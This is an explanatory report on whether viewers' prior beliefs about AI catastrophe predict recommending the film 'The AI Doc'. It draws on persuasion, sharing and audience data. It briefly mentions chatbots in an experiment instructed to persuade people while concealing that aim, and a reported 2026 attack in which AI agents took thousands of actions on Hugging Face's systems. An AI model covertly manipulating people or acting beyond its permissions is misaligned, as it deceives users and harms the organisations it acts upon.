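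### What a direct test would need

The Existential Risk Observatory, the organisers of the Harvard talk and Wilson all asked about people's views on AI risk, but none of them reported whether anyone would recommend or share what they had seen. The closest measure of this is Roniger's question about starting a conversation, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, but someone can discuss the risks without recommending the article they read.

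Organisers of a screening of *The AI Doc* could fill this gap with two questions. Before the film, they could ask each viewer to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Afterwards, they could ask the viewer to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the film to a friend. The organisers could then calculate the correlation between the two answers.

A survey would need many viewers to measure a weak correlation between initial position and recommending or sharing. If 100 people answered and the correlation was 0.1, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.29, or from a small negative correlation to an almost medium positive one. With 1,000 people, the range would be 0.04 to 0.16. A small survey that finds no significant correlation therefore can't establish that initial position makes no difference.

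The correlation coefficient could also miss a strong pattern. Suppose the most worried viewers recommend the film because it supports their case, the most optimistic recommend it because it includes their side, and people in the middle don't recommend it. The coefficient could be close to zero even though initial position strongly predicts recommending. The organisers would see this if they also compared the average recommendation at each level of initial belief.

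Asking viewers whether the film changed their minds wouldn't be a good substitute, since people are poor judges of this. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a developer of a chatbot that argues AI could kill everyone discusses users' answers to a similar question. Some users gave the chatbot 0 out of 10 because they were already convinced, but a couple of AI safety researchers, who presumably already agreed too, responded positively. The developer also worried that the people who gave ratings were unusual.

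People can like a message without changing their minds. The AI experts in Field's study responded favourably to the AI safety texts they read, but their opinions barely changed. An expert who responded this way might still recommend the text to a student.

Even a well-worded question about recommending would measure only whether viewers intend to recommend, and people's answers can be misleading. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate campaign experiment in which people said a gentle, polite message would motivate them. But when the researchers tested advertisements on 350,000 people on Facebook, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, as did pictures of floods. The advertisements only required a click, so the test doesn't show what people would have shared. The result is still a good reason to give each viewer a personal link to the trailer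 and count how many friends open it.

### Reviews of *The AI Doc*

On Rotten Tomatoes, 87% of the film's more than 100 ratings from verified ticket buyers were positive. The site doesn't record what these viewers believed about AI beforehand, so the score can't show whether worried viewers liked the film more than sceptical ones.

Some reviewers reveal their initial position. Zvi, who has long worried about extinction, called the film brilliant and recommended seeing it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described himself as "marinated" in the debate, thought it would be an excellent introduction for newcomers. An audience reviewer on Rotten Tomatoes called the film "decent enough" but complained that it added little because "we know the risks". All three already knew the arguments, but they differed in how warmly they recommended the film and to whom.

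People who reject the warnings also disagreed about the film. Beff Jezos praised it, but Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) attacked it, partly for its treatment of Tristan Harris, whose call to action closes the film. The article objected that Harris was not a neutral guide because his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included coordinating messages about existential risk.

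These examples show that people with similar initial positions can reach different verdicts, but not how often they do. People who publish reviews tend to have strong opinions, and most of these reviewers follow AI closely. A cinema audience would include many people who had never thought about the subject, and their recommendations might depend much more or much less on their initial beliefs.

The film ends with a QR code for a website, where 6,948 people had signed by early April 2026, according to Slashdot. This figure measures what people did, but not what they believed beforehand or how many viewers didn't sign. Some signers may have found the website without seeing the film.

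### Petitions and chatbots

We have to look beyond AI risk for an experiment that recorded both people's initial position and a real act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI chatbots could persuade people to sign real British petitions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 UK adults through Prolific for two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, and some people took part in both.

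The researchers first asked people to rate their support for a petition and the organisation behind it, each from 1 to 7. They then randomly assigned most people to talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as recycling. The conversations took about seven minutes on average. Everyone then rated the petition again and had a chance to sign it straight away. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and submitted the form.

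The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also raised the share who let money go to the organisation instead of another charity, by 11.3 points in the first study and 6.1 in the second. Attitudes changed much less. In the second study, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

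None of the petitions was about AI catastrophe. One opposed facial recognition, and another called for action to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The others covered subjects such as child poverty, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. In the first study, which included the nuclear war petition, the effects on signing were fairly consistent across petitions, so the results don't seem to be limited to everyday causes.

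Unlike a film, a chatbot can answer each person's objections and ask them directly to sign. Participants were also paid to talk to it. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to how many people would act after seeing *The AI Doc*. The experiment is more useful for finding out whether the messages that change minds also lead people to act.

### Why the low correlation doesn't settle the question

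Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot versions with larger effects on people's attitudes also had larger effects on their actions. The first study tested 15 versions, combining five AI models with three kinds of instructions. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. The second study compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

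Each point in the calculation is a version of the chatbot, not a person, so the result doesn't show whether people's beliefs predict what they do. Suppose three chatbots each talk to 100 people who already support a petition and 100 who don't. The first doesn't change anyone's attitude, the second changes attitudes slightly and the third changes them a lot. After each chatbot, 60 of the initial supporters and 10 of the others sign. The chatbots' effects on attitudes don't predict their effects on signing, since 70 people sign each time. But initial position strongly predicts who signs, because initial supporters are six times as likely to sign as the others.

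The correlations are also very uncertain because the first study has only 15 points and the second has eight. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first study and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Thousands of people took part, but adding more people to each version would make each point more precise without increasing the number of points.

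Chance may also have hidden a link between the versions' effects on attitudes and on signing. In the first study, each version had about 430 participants, so chance could easily move its signing rate by two percentage points. The real differences between versions may have been no larger than that. For example, instructions to give people information about the issue raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the other instructions. If the versions all raised signing by about the same amount, there was very little variation in signing for their effects on attitudes to predict.

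The second study provides better evidence that changing minds and producing action are different tasks. The eight strategies differed in how many signatures they produced, by more than chance would explain. Giving people facts and evidence about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

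The same pattern held for how much people said they had learned. The versions that people said taught them the most also changed attitudes the most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies, but the correlations between learning and signing were slightly negative and far from significant. A film full of facts about AI might therefore change more minds than one that gives viewers a plan for contacting Congress, but lead fewer viewers to contact Congress. Still, even the least effective strategy greatly increased signatures, so facts didn't put people off signing.

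### Persuading doubters and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared people by their initial opinions. They counted anyone who rated their agreement with the petition above 5 out of 7 before the conversation as a supporter. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among non-supporters, but the increase in signing came mainly from supporters.

This makes sense if the two groups lacked different things. A woman who has always disliked factory farming already believes that pigs suffer, but she may never have come across a petition about it, so seven minutes of conversation could be enough to get her to sign. A man who has no objection to factory farming might move from 3 to 4 on the scale and still not support the petition enough to give his name and email address.

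The pattern implies that a message can make initial position a better predictor of action. Suppose 20% of supporters and 5% of other people would sign a petition after a conversation about recycling, a gap of 15 percentage points. If a persuasive conversation raised those figures to 45% and 10%, the gap would grow to 35 points. These numbers are invented, but the gap would widen in any experiment where supporters started out more willing to sign and also responded more strongly.

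Supporters also had less room to move up the scale, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain why supporters' attitudes changed less. They describe the comparison between supporters and others as exploratory, so it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

The researchers have made their data public, so it would be easy to find out more. Anyone could calculate how well initial support predicted signing among the people who talked about recycling, and then do the same for those who had the persuasive conversation. The result would still be about signing petitions rather than recommending or sharing, but it would link each person's initial belief to their own action.

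If the pattern holds for films, viewers who were already worried about AI would be the most likely to contact Congress after *The AI Doc*, even if the film changed other viewers' minds more. Sharing is harder to predict because, unlike signing a petition, forwarding a film doesn't require taking a side.

Two other sources on AI address who takes action, but neither isolates the effect of initial position. In Social Change Lab's trial with British adults, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Some participants may have already been angry, while others became angry as they read, so this result doesn't separate existing anger from anger the message caused.

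Trippenbach and colleagues looked for members of the public whom campaigners could mobilise. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to sort respondents into 20 groups, then picked out five that combined concern about AI, or a belief that it threatened their jobs, with a greater tendency to take civic action. One of the two groups they recommend targeting is the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", so people who like technology can still be promising recruits. Because the researchers chose the groups for both concern and civic action, we can't infer from the selection that one predicts the other.

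### Two videos by the same team

80,000 Hours (2025) provides the only comparison of sharing between two AI risk videos. Its video about AI 2027 got 4% of its traffic from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for its next video, about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team concluded that the second video was less shareable, and said people had shared the first one more in group chats and on social media.

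At the time of the comparison, the AI 2027 video had 8.9 million views and the Grok video had 2.7 million. If the percentages refer to views, about 356,000 views of the AI 2027 video came from outside YouTube, compared with about 30,000 for the Grok video.

The Grok video got a smaller share of its traffic from outside than the AI 2027 video did, even though viewers responded to it better. About 5.7% of its views led to a like, compared with 4% for AI 2027, and people watched an average of 35% of it, compared with 29%. This suggests that the videos viewers like most aren't always the ones they send to friends. But with only two videos, almost any other difference between them could be the reason. AI 2027 was already a popular subject, and the team thought its video had a stronger emotional ending and benefited from being the first on a new channel.

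External traffic can also include people who followed a link in the organisation's own newsletter, which went to 500,000 people. The newsletter probably isn't the main source of AI 2027's external traffic, since even if one recipient in ten had clicked, they would have supplied only about 0.6% of the video's views. But a single popular website can send thousands of visitors, so high external traffic doesn't mean that many viewers shared the video.

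The external traffic measure misses recommendations made on YouTube itself. Hank Green, a well-known video maker, told his followers there to watch the Grok video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. People who took his advice were already on YouTube, so they wouldn't count as external traffic. The team couldn't see a clear effect on total views either, though many new subscribers said they had come because of him.

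The traffic figures also can't show whether sharing is related to belief. When someone opens a link from a group chat, YouTube can record where the click came from, but not whether the sender was frightened by the video, thought it was nonsense or just admired the production.

80,000 Hours heard from a few people who recommended the AI 2027 video. Two members of an online chat at Constellation, a research centre that hosts many people working on AI safety, said it was the one thing they would tell a friend to read or watch about AI risk. They were probably worried about AI long before they saw it. But 80,000 Hours was much more likely to hear from people like them than from a sceptic who had sent the video to a friend, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that worried viewers are more likely to share it.

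## Why might initial beliefs be a poor guide to sharing?

People often pass on things that moved them or might help a friend, so someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could still recommend a good film about it. A strong link between beliefs and recommendations can also look weak in a survey if most of the audience already agrees or gives unreliable answers. But in studies of political news and COVID-19, people were more willing to share what matched their views. None of this research concerns AI catastrophe, and most of it used headlines or articles rather than films.

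### Emotion and usefulness

Berger and Milkman (2011) studied what kinds of articles people share in *What Makes Online Content Viral?* They tracked 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008, about 20% of which made the paper's most e-mailed list. People who didn't know the hypotheses rated 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked and for how useful, interesting and surprising they were. The table shows how an article's chance of making the list changed when it scored one standard deviation higher on each quality.

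| Quality | Change in chance of making the list |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical usefulness | +30% |
| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Surprise | +14% |
| Sadness | −16% |

These are relative changes, so a 34% increase would raise an article's chance from 20% to about 27%. The figures are adjusted for how prominently the newspaper displayed each article.

A film can have most of these qualities for viewers with very different initial beliefs. A woman who thinks extinction is far-fetched might still leave *The AI Doc* angry at AI companies, or think it would help her brother choose a career. But initial beliefs may still influence sharing partly through emotion, since someone who is sure the danger is imaginary is unlikely to find the film frightening. Berger and Milkman compared articles, not readers, and didn't know what the people who e-mailed the articles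 believed.

*The impact of content sentiment and emotionality on content virality* (Heimbach and Hinz, 2016) repeated the study with a German news magazine and found broadly similar results, though not every effect reappeared.

Berger and Milkman's explanation is less certain. They think anger and awe lead people to share because these emotions are physically arousing, while sadness makes people passive. In one of their experiments, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Those who read a version meant to anger them rated their likelihood of sharing it at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for those who read a milder version. But in the version meant to anger readers, the airline also refused to pay, which gave them more reason to warn their friends.

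An earlier experiment by Berger, with 40 students, found that arousal unrelated to an article made people more likely to share it. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* describes two replications, with 111 and 160 students, and neither found any effect. Arousal alone probably doesn't lead people to share, although their feelings about the content still might.

*Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?* (2019) studied video advertisements, which are closer to film, and compared thousands of viewers' facial reactions with sharing. Smiles and wrinkled noses were associated with more sharing, and furrowed brows and downturned mouths with less. The later parts of a video seemed to matter more, which fits 80,000 Hours' view that its AI 2027 video was more shareable partly because of its emotional ending. A film that leaves viewers sad could impress them without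 making them want to share it.

In an experiment on climate change, messages affected belief and sharing differently. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short online exercises or to a comparison group that read a literary passage. An exercise designed to provoke negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, while the exercise that raised belief most did so by only 2.3%. The emotional exercise made even climate sceptics more willing to share, though it reduced their support for climate policies.

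However, participants decided whether to share a fact about eating less meat and dairy, not the material that had upset them. The researchers also had to estimate what people in the exercise groups believed beforehand.

### Believing a story and sharing it

People are sometimes willing to share news they don't believe. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false. They randomly assigned one group to judge whether each headline was accurate, and another to say whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was only 5.9 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Only 16% of Republicans in the first group believed a false headline about the arrest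 of hundreds of migrants with suicide vests, but 51% of those in the second group would consider sharing it.

Initial position still mattered in this experiment, as people were 19.3 points more willing to share headlines that favoured their own party than those that favoured the other. *Are we willing to share what we believe is true?* (Piksa, Noworyta and colleagues, 2023) found something similar among 199 Americans shown news items about COVID-19. Their willingness to like and share an item depended more on whether it fitted their existing view of the pandemic than on whether it was true. Only 13 of them thought the pandemic was a hoax, so the result mostly describes people who took it seriously.

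Which of these findings applies to a film about AI depends on how people think about AI risk. Their beliefs may have little effect on what they share if they treat it as a factual question, like whether the police arrested someone, but the link could be strong if AI risk becomes a matter of party loyalty.

Pennycook and colleagues think people share false news mainly because they aren't thinking about accuracy when they decide. In one experiment, the researchers attributed about half of people's willingness to share false headlines to inattention, a third to believing the headlines were true, and the remaining 16% to caring more about something other than accuracy. Inattention is a less convincing explanation for recommending a film about AI risk, because someone who has just watched people argue about that risk at length has probably wondered whether it is real.

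When Pennycook and colleagues first asked people to judge the accuracy of a single headline, the gap between their willingness to share true and false news roughly doubled. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* reports a replication of a related experiment on COVID-19 headlines. The first 701 participants showed no significant effect, and a small one appeared only after the researchers added 882 more. But in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel, Rathje and colleagues, who disagreed about whether such prompts work for conservatives, combined 21 studies and found an improvement in all 70 of their analyses. The effect is probably real but small.

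A questionnaire at a screening could have a similar effect. If viewers have to estimate the risk of catastrophe just before watching, they may rely on that estimate more than usual when deciding whether to recommend the film. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking for the estimate when people book their tickets.

The link between belief and sharing can be fairly strong when the same people report both. In *Thinking together* (2026), about 110 people judged the accuracy of several health stories and said whether they would share them. People who believed a story were more willing to share it, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. But a general view of AI risk is less closely related to recommending a whole film than belief in a story is to sharing it.

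Some people also share much more than others, whatever the subject. *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media* used a common scale to compare predictors of willingness to share false stories. The general tendency to share political information scored 0.51, compared with 0.11 for political ideology. If some viewers recommend almost every film they see and others never recommend anything, their habits will obscure any effect of their beliefs.

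### What friends will think

A viewer who finds a film convincing might keep quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. Researchers don't appear to have tested this for AI risk, but Baek, Hyon and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived community alignment increases information sharing*, found that people share more when they expect others to see things as they do. In one of their experiments, 300 people chose a news article and imagined posting it to a Facebook group. They were more willing to post it when told that most members were similar to them than when told that most were different. A worried viewer with sceptical friends might therefore share a film about AI less than a mildly curious viewer whose friends often discuss AI.

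Social pressure also seems to matter for sharing climate information. *Machine learning identifies key individual and nation-level factors predicting climate-relevant beliefs* (Todorova, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 4,635 people in the comparison group of the 63-country experiment. People motivated to protect the environment by outside pressure were more willing to share climate information, but no more likely to believe in climate change. Conservatives believed in climate change less than liberals did but, after adjusting for other characteristics, were more willing to share information about it.

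People rarely say that they share things to be liked. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, participants gave more weight to whether a story was true, whether it supported a moral conviction and whether others could help check it. They may have been honest, or they may have been reluctant to admit that they wanted approval. People also expect sharing a headline to improve their reputation more when they think it is accurate, according to *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth*. A viewer convinced by a film may therefore expect that recommending it will make them look well informed rather than alarmist.

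People who doubt a claim may still share it to get someone else's opinion. *No one is immune to misinformation* asked subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter why they had shared claims they were unsure about. About 38% wanted a second opinion, and 37% thought the claim seemed interesting. Similarly, a sceptic might send *The AI Doc* to a friend who works in software and ask what he thinks, or recommend it as a good introduction to an argument she rejects. A convinced viewer might find the film too weak to recommend, or too basic, like the Rotten Tomatoes reviewer who already knew the risks. If such reactions are common, they could cancel out people's tendency to share what they agree with, but there don't seem to be any data on how common they are.

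### When both extremes recommend the film

Berger and Milkman cite earlier research in which customers talked most about a product or service when they were very satisfied or very dissatisfied. If viewers with extreme views on AI behave the same way, the relation between initial position and recommending will be U-shaped. Suppose five viewers give these answers:

| Initial estimate of the risk | Recommendation (out of 10) |
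|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 6 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 6 |
| 90% | 9 |

The average estimate is 50% and the average recommendation is 7. To find the correlation, we multiply each viewer's distance from one average by their distance from the other. For the first viewer, this is −40 × 2 = −80. The products for the other viewers are 20, 0, −20 and 80. They add up to zero, so the correlation is zero, even though each viewer's estimate perfectly predicts their recommendation. If we replace each estimate with its distance from 50% in either direction, the correlation with recommending is 0.96.

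The correlation would also be 0.96 if the audience had included only the three viewers who began at 50% or higher. A narrower audience reveals the link in this example, although it hides the link when the relation is a straight line.

### An audience that mostly agrees

If most of an audience already agrees about AI risk, their initial beliefs differ little and so are unlikely to predict who recommends the film. Universities have the same problem when they check whether an entrance test predicts success, because they see later results only for the students they admitted. If nearly all of those students had high scores, the differences between their scores are small compared with everything else that affects their results.

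The formula for this effect, called range restriction, is:

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

R is the correlation in the whole public, r is the correlation in the audience, and u is the standard deviation of the audience's initial views divided by the public's. RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, gives the same formula in reverse, for estimating R from r. If R is 0.40 and the audience's views are half as spread out as the public's, then r = 0.20 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.04), or about 0.21.

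How much an audience's beliefs vary can depend on the question. At the Harvard talk, 93% of people already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, so agreement could hardly have predicted sharing. But their estimates of the risk varied widely.

An audience's views may also be fairly diverse because people choose a film more for its subject than for a belief they hold. Suppose interest in AI and estimates of the risk have a correlation of 0.5, and the audience's interest is half as spread out as the public's. By a formula in *Indirect Selection*, the audience's estimates would still be about 90% as spread out as the public's. The halving in the example above would therefore require an audience selected much more strongly for its beliefs.

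Losing viewers after the film can cause the same problem. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) used simulations to show that analyzing only the students who turned out most successful also distorts the correlation between test scores and success. If only viewers who loved a film return the final questionnaire, their recommendations will all be high, so there will be little variation for their initial positions to predict.

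### Unreliable answers

The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them, with the rest being noise. In the AI Impacts poll, for example, many people who used sliders probably changed their estimates by accident. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Rearranged, it shows how much noise weakens a correlation:

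observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the question about initial position has a reliability of 0.7 and the question about recommending has a reliability of 0.6, the audience's correlation of 0.21 falls to 0.21 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.14.

These must be the reliabilities within the audience. According to the CBU statistics Wiki, from a research unit at Cambridge, measurement error is more likely to distort a correlation when people's answers have a restricted range. If 0.7 were instead the reliability among the public, the audience's answers would have the same noise but smaller real differences, so the reliability within the audience would fall to about 0.37 and the correlation to about 0.10.

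The next table shows how many people a study needs to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation (80% power) if the true correlation is r. The number is about 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

| Who answers | Correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole public, with no noise | 0.40 | 47 |
| An audience with half the spread, with no noise | 0.21 | about 170 |
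| The same audience, with noisy answers | 0.14 | about 400 |

Kestin and Soares could match 89 people. A study of that size would have 80% power only for a correlation of about 0.29 or stronger, and would miss a true correlation of 0.14 about three times out of four.

If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 in the public means that about 63% of the more worried half would give an above-average recommendation, compared with 37% of the less worried half. At a correlation of 0.14, the figures are 54% and 46%. Organisers who saw the second pair could easily conclude that beliefs hardly matter, even though the difference in the public is large.

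Researchers can use both formulas in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but the result is often very uncertain. If a study of 400 people found a correlation of 0.14, the plausible range for the correlation among the public would be about 0.13 to 0.61, even if the researchers knew the exact reliabilities and spread. Moss also gives an example where the correction produces a correlation above 1, which is impossible.

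### Telling the explanations apart

Organisers of a screening could test most of these explanations with a few extra questions. They could ask viewers to estimate the risk when they book and again when they arrive. After the film, they could ask viewers how good it was, whom they would recommend it to and how they think those people would react.

If noise is hiding the link between beliefs and recommending, the two estimates will often disagree, and averaging them should make the link stronger. If the audience is too narrow, its estimates will be less spread out than the public's, and the link should be stronger at a screening for a random sample of the public. If the relationship is U-shaped, the distance of viewers' estimates from the middle of the scale should predict recommending better than the estimates themselves.

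If people fear seeming alarmist, their beliefs should predict sharing better when they expect their friends to agree. Worried viewers with sceptical friends might then recommend the film in an anonymous questionnaire but never post about it.

If viewers recommend the film because it is well made, their ratings of its quality should predict recommendations among both worried and sceptical people. But beliefs could still affect recommendations even if worried and sceptical viewers who gave the film the same rating were equally likely to recommend it. The worried viewers may have rated it more highly because they agreed with it.

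If a large and varied audience gives consistent answers, and people recommend the film equally often whatever their initial beliefs, those beliefs probably have little effect on how many people recommend it. They could still affect whom people tell and why. A worried viewer might send the film to her representative in Congress and a sceptic might suggest it to his debating club, but both would give the same answer if asked only whether they would recommend it.

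## Who chooses to watch, and can a film move public opinion as a whole?

One film is unlikely to change national opinion much. Even a popular documentary reaches a small share of the public, and many of its viewers were already worried. Online videos about AI catastrophic risk reach far more people at a lower cost, but nobody seems to have measured how much the most popular ones change viewers' beliefs. Polls suggest that Americans have become more worried about AI, but people who saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas can account for almost none of the rise.

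### From one audience to a whole country

A film's total influence depends on how many people watch it, who they are, how much their views change and how many other people they influence. Suppose one million Americans see a film about AI catastrophic risk, and 80% of them were already worried about that risk. Suppose also that the film has a large effect on the other 200,000, and half of them become worried. The United States has about 270 million adults, so those 100,000 people would raise the share who are worried by about 0.04 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect that change, because its margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

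If only 40% of the million viewers had been worried beforehand, the same success rate would have made 300,000 more people worried. That is three times as many, but it would still have shifted public opinion by only 0.11 points.

Viewers can also bring in other viewers. The Center for Humane Technology (2026), in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms*, asked its readers to share the film with five people. If 100,000 people saw it and every viewer brought in five new ones, the fourth round alone would add 62.5 million. But if only one viewer in ten did this, each viewer would bring in an average of 0.5 others. The audience would grow by 50,000, then 25,000, then 12,500, and the total would never pass 200,000. In general, if each viewer brings in an average of k others and k is below 1, the final audience is the starting audience divided by (1 − k).

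### How many people saw *The AI Doc*?

Focus Features opened the film in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It earned $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 over its two-week run. If tickets cost an average of $12, about 106,000 people went, or one American adult in 2,500. At that price, the average cinema sold about 68 tickets over the three-day opening weekend.

Takings fell by 62% in the second week, so any recommendations viewers made didn't bring in enough people to replace the first week's audience. The drop doesn't mean that viewers disliked the film, because most films lose much of their audience that quickly.

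Far more people saw the trailer, which had 5.8 million YouTube views according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. That is about 55 views for every cinema ticket. If the trailer alone makes people even slightly more worried, its total effect could be larger than the cinema run's.

The film reached Netflix and other streaming services on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology wrote that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, which measures access rather than viewing. Netflix's weekly charts cover only its most popular titles, and *The AI Doc* wasn't among that week's ten most-watched English-language films in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). The tenth, *Shrek*, had 2.2 million views, so *The AI Doc* had at most about that many on Netflix in its first six days. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours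 watched by the running time, so two people who each watched half the film count as one view. There don't seem to be public figures for the other services.

A documentary about a real incident did better. Netflix's *AI Gone Wild* reconstructs the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took some 17,000 actions on the company's systems (Pozirekides, 2026, *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*). It had 5.1 million views in its first week, according to The Futon Critic, more than twice the most that *The AI Doc* could have had in its first week on Netflix. This fits the reactions of Engagious's focus groups, who took catastrophe more seriously after hearing about the same attack. But promotion and running time also affect views, and *The AI Doc* had already been in cinemas and on sale for home viewing.

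Nobody appears to have published an exit poll of the cinema audience for *The AI Doc*, which could have shown how many viewers were already worried. *Melania*, a documentary about the American first lady, shows how selective an audience can be. Early in 2026, it had a strong opening for a political documentary and received an A from CinemaScore, which polls moviegoers. The industry analyst David A. Gross told NPR that the audience "matches with the Trump fan base" (Michigan Public, 2026). The A therefore shows that Melania Trump's admirers enjoyed the film, but it is not evidence that the film won her new ones. The high Rotten Tomatoes audience score for *The AI Doc* has the same limitation.

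### Cheap hours on YouTube

The two 80,000 Hours videos had much larger audiences than the film had in cinemas. These figures are from December 2025, and the costs include staff time.

| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

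People spent more than seven times as many hours on the AI 2027 video as on *The AI Doc* in American cinemas, assuming every ticket buyer stayed to the end. But the average view of the video lasted just over nine minutes. Many people probably left almost immediately while others watched the whole video. Far fewer than 8.9 million therefore saw the emotional ending that the team thought helped it spread. The number of Americans who watched may be much smaller than the number of views, because some viewers come back and YouTube can reach people in any country.

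80,000 Hours thinks an hour of viewing could be anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth as valuable as an hour spent reading its website. On that estimate, the AI 2027 video cost between $0.33 and $33 per equivalent hour of reading. The team argues that even the high figure compares well with its other programmes, but admits that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior".

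In the comments, Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours said the team had not yet settled on a measure of impact but hoped to choose and share one within the next quarter or two. No impact evaluation seems to have appeared since. When Messinger and Floyd announced the channel's third long video in 2026, they reported that the Grok video had passed 3 million views, but gave no evidence about viewers' beliefs. One reader worried that the new video was too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one.

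### Paying popular creators

Campaign groups can also pay to reach an audience that someone else has built. ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

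This kind of sponsorship grew quickly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme in 2025, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their content during that time to be about AI's effects on society. One creator had made videos about romance novels, and another had a mostly female audience in Africa, Britain and the United States.

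Sponsorship partly avoids self-selection. People subscribe to *SciShow* because they like science, so a sponsored episode reaches many who would never buy a ticket for a film about AI. These viewers may also be easier to persuade, as were the followers of the less political creators in Chmel and colleagues' experiment. But some sponsored videos explain how fast AI is improving or describe odd behaviour by existing systems without warning of catastrophe, so not every view counts as exposure to a warning about extinction.

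Green said he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", yet he accepted ControlAI's sponsorship and urged his followers to watch the Grok video twice. He wants his viewers to hear a variety of opinions. His example shows that someone who doubts the danger can still promote a work about AI risk, but one person can't show how common this is, and payment may have influenced his decision to accept the sponsorship.

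Opponents of the campaigns question their motives. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Donald Trump accuse the AI safety movement of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic over its competitors. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. The accusation is reasonable to check, but it doesn't fit every campaign, because some of the groups want all work on superintelligent AI to stop, including Anthropic's. The critics also have a stake in the outcome, since regulation could restrict the companies that fund them.

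David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sacks is claiming that campaigns have changed national opinion, and the campaigners want their donors to believe the same thing. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate how persuasive this media is, and neither has produced experimental evidence of its effect.

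### What does a dollar buy?

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by what donors get for their money. They started with the minutes people spent watching, then adjusted for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience factor is 1 for a random person and higher for people with more influence. Abramovitch suggests it could reach a billion for an audience of only the US president. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 (the opposite of the message the donor wants) to 1 (exactly that message). Dividing the result by the cost gives a score for each channel.

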